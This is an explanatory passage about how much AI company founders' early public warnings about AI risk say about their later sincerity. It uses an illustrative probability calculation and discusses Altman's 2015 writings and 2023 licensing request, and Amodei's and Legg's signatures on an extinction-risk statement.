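A founder's early warning is weaker evidence of what he believed years later than of what he believed at the time, and a calculation with invented figures gives an idea of how much weaker. Suppose a warning in 2015 makes it 86% likely that the founder was worried then. Suppose also that 80% of worried founders are still worried eight years later, and that 20% of those who were pretending have become worried. The chance that he was worried in 2023 is then 86% × 80% plus 14% × 20%, or about 72%. Without the warning, starting from even odds that he was worried in 2015, it would be 50%. The warning is still useful evidence, but what the founder did in between matters as much.

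Altman published both his fears about AI and his idea for a new agency before he had an AI company, so he did not invent them to advertise ChatGPT or shut out its competitors. His milder answers to the Senate also suggest that he was not trying to frighten the public as much as he could. Amodei's signature on the extinction statement is unsurprising given his research and advice from 2015 to 2017, and so is Legg's.

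The record doesn't show why Altman asked for licences in May 2023 in particular, or how much he cared that they would burden smaller rivals. He had been thinking since 2015 about when a call for regulation would suit his laboratory. The record also can't show what he would have done if a rule had favoured his competitors, because nobody offered him one.
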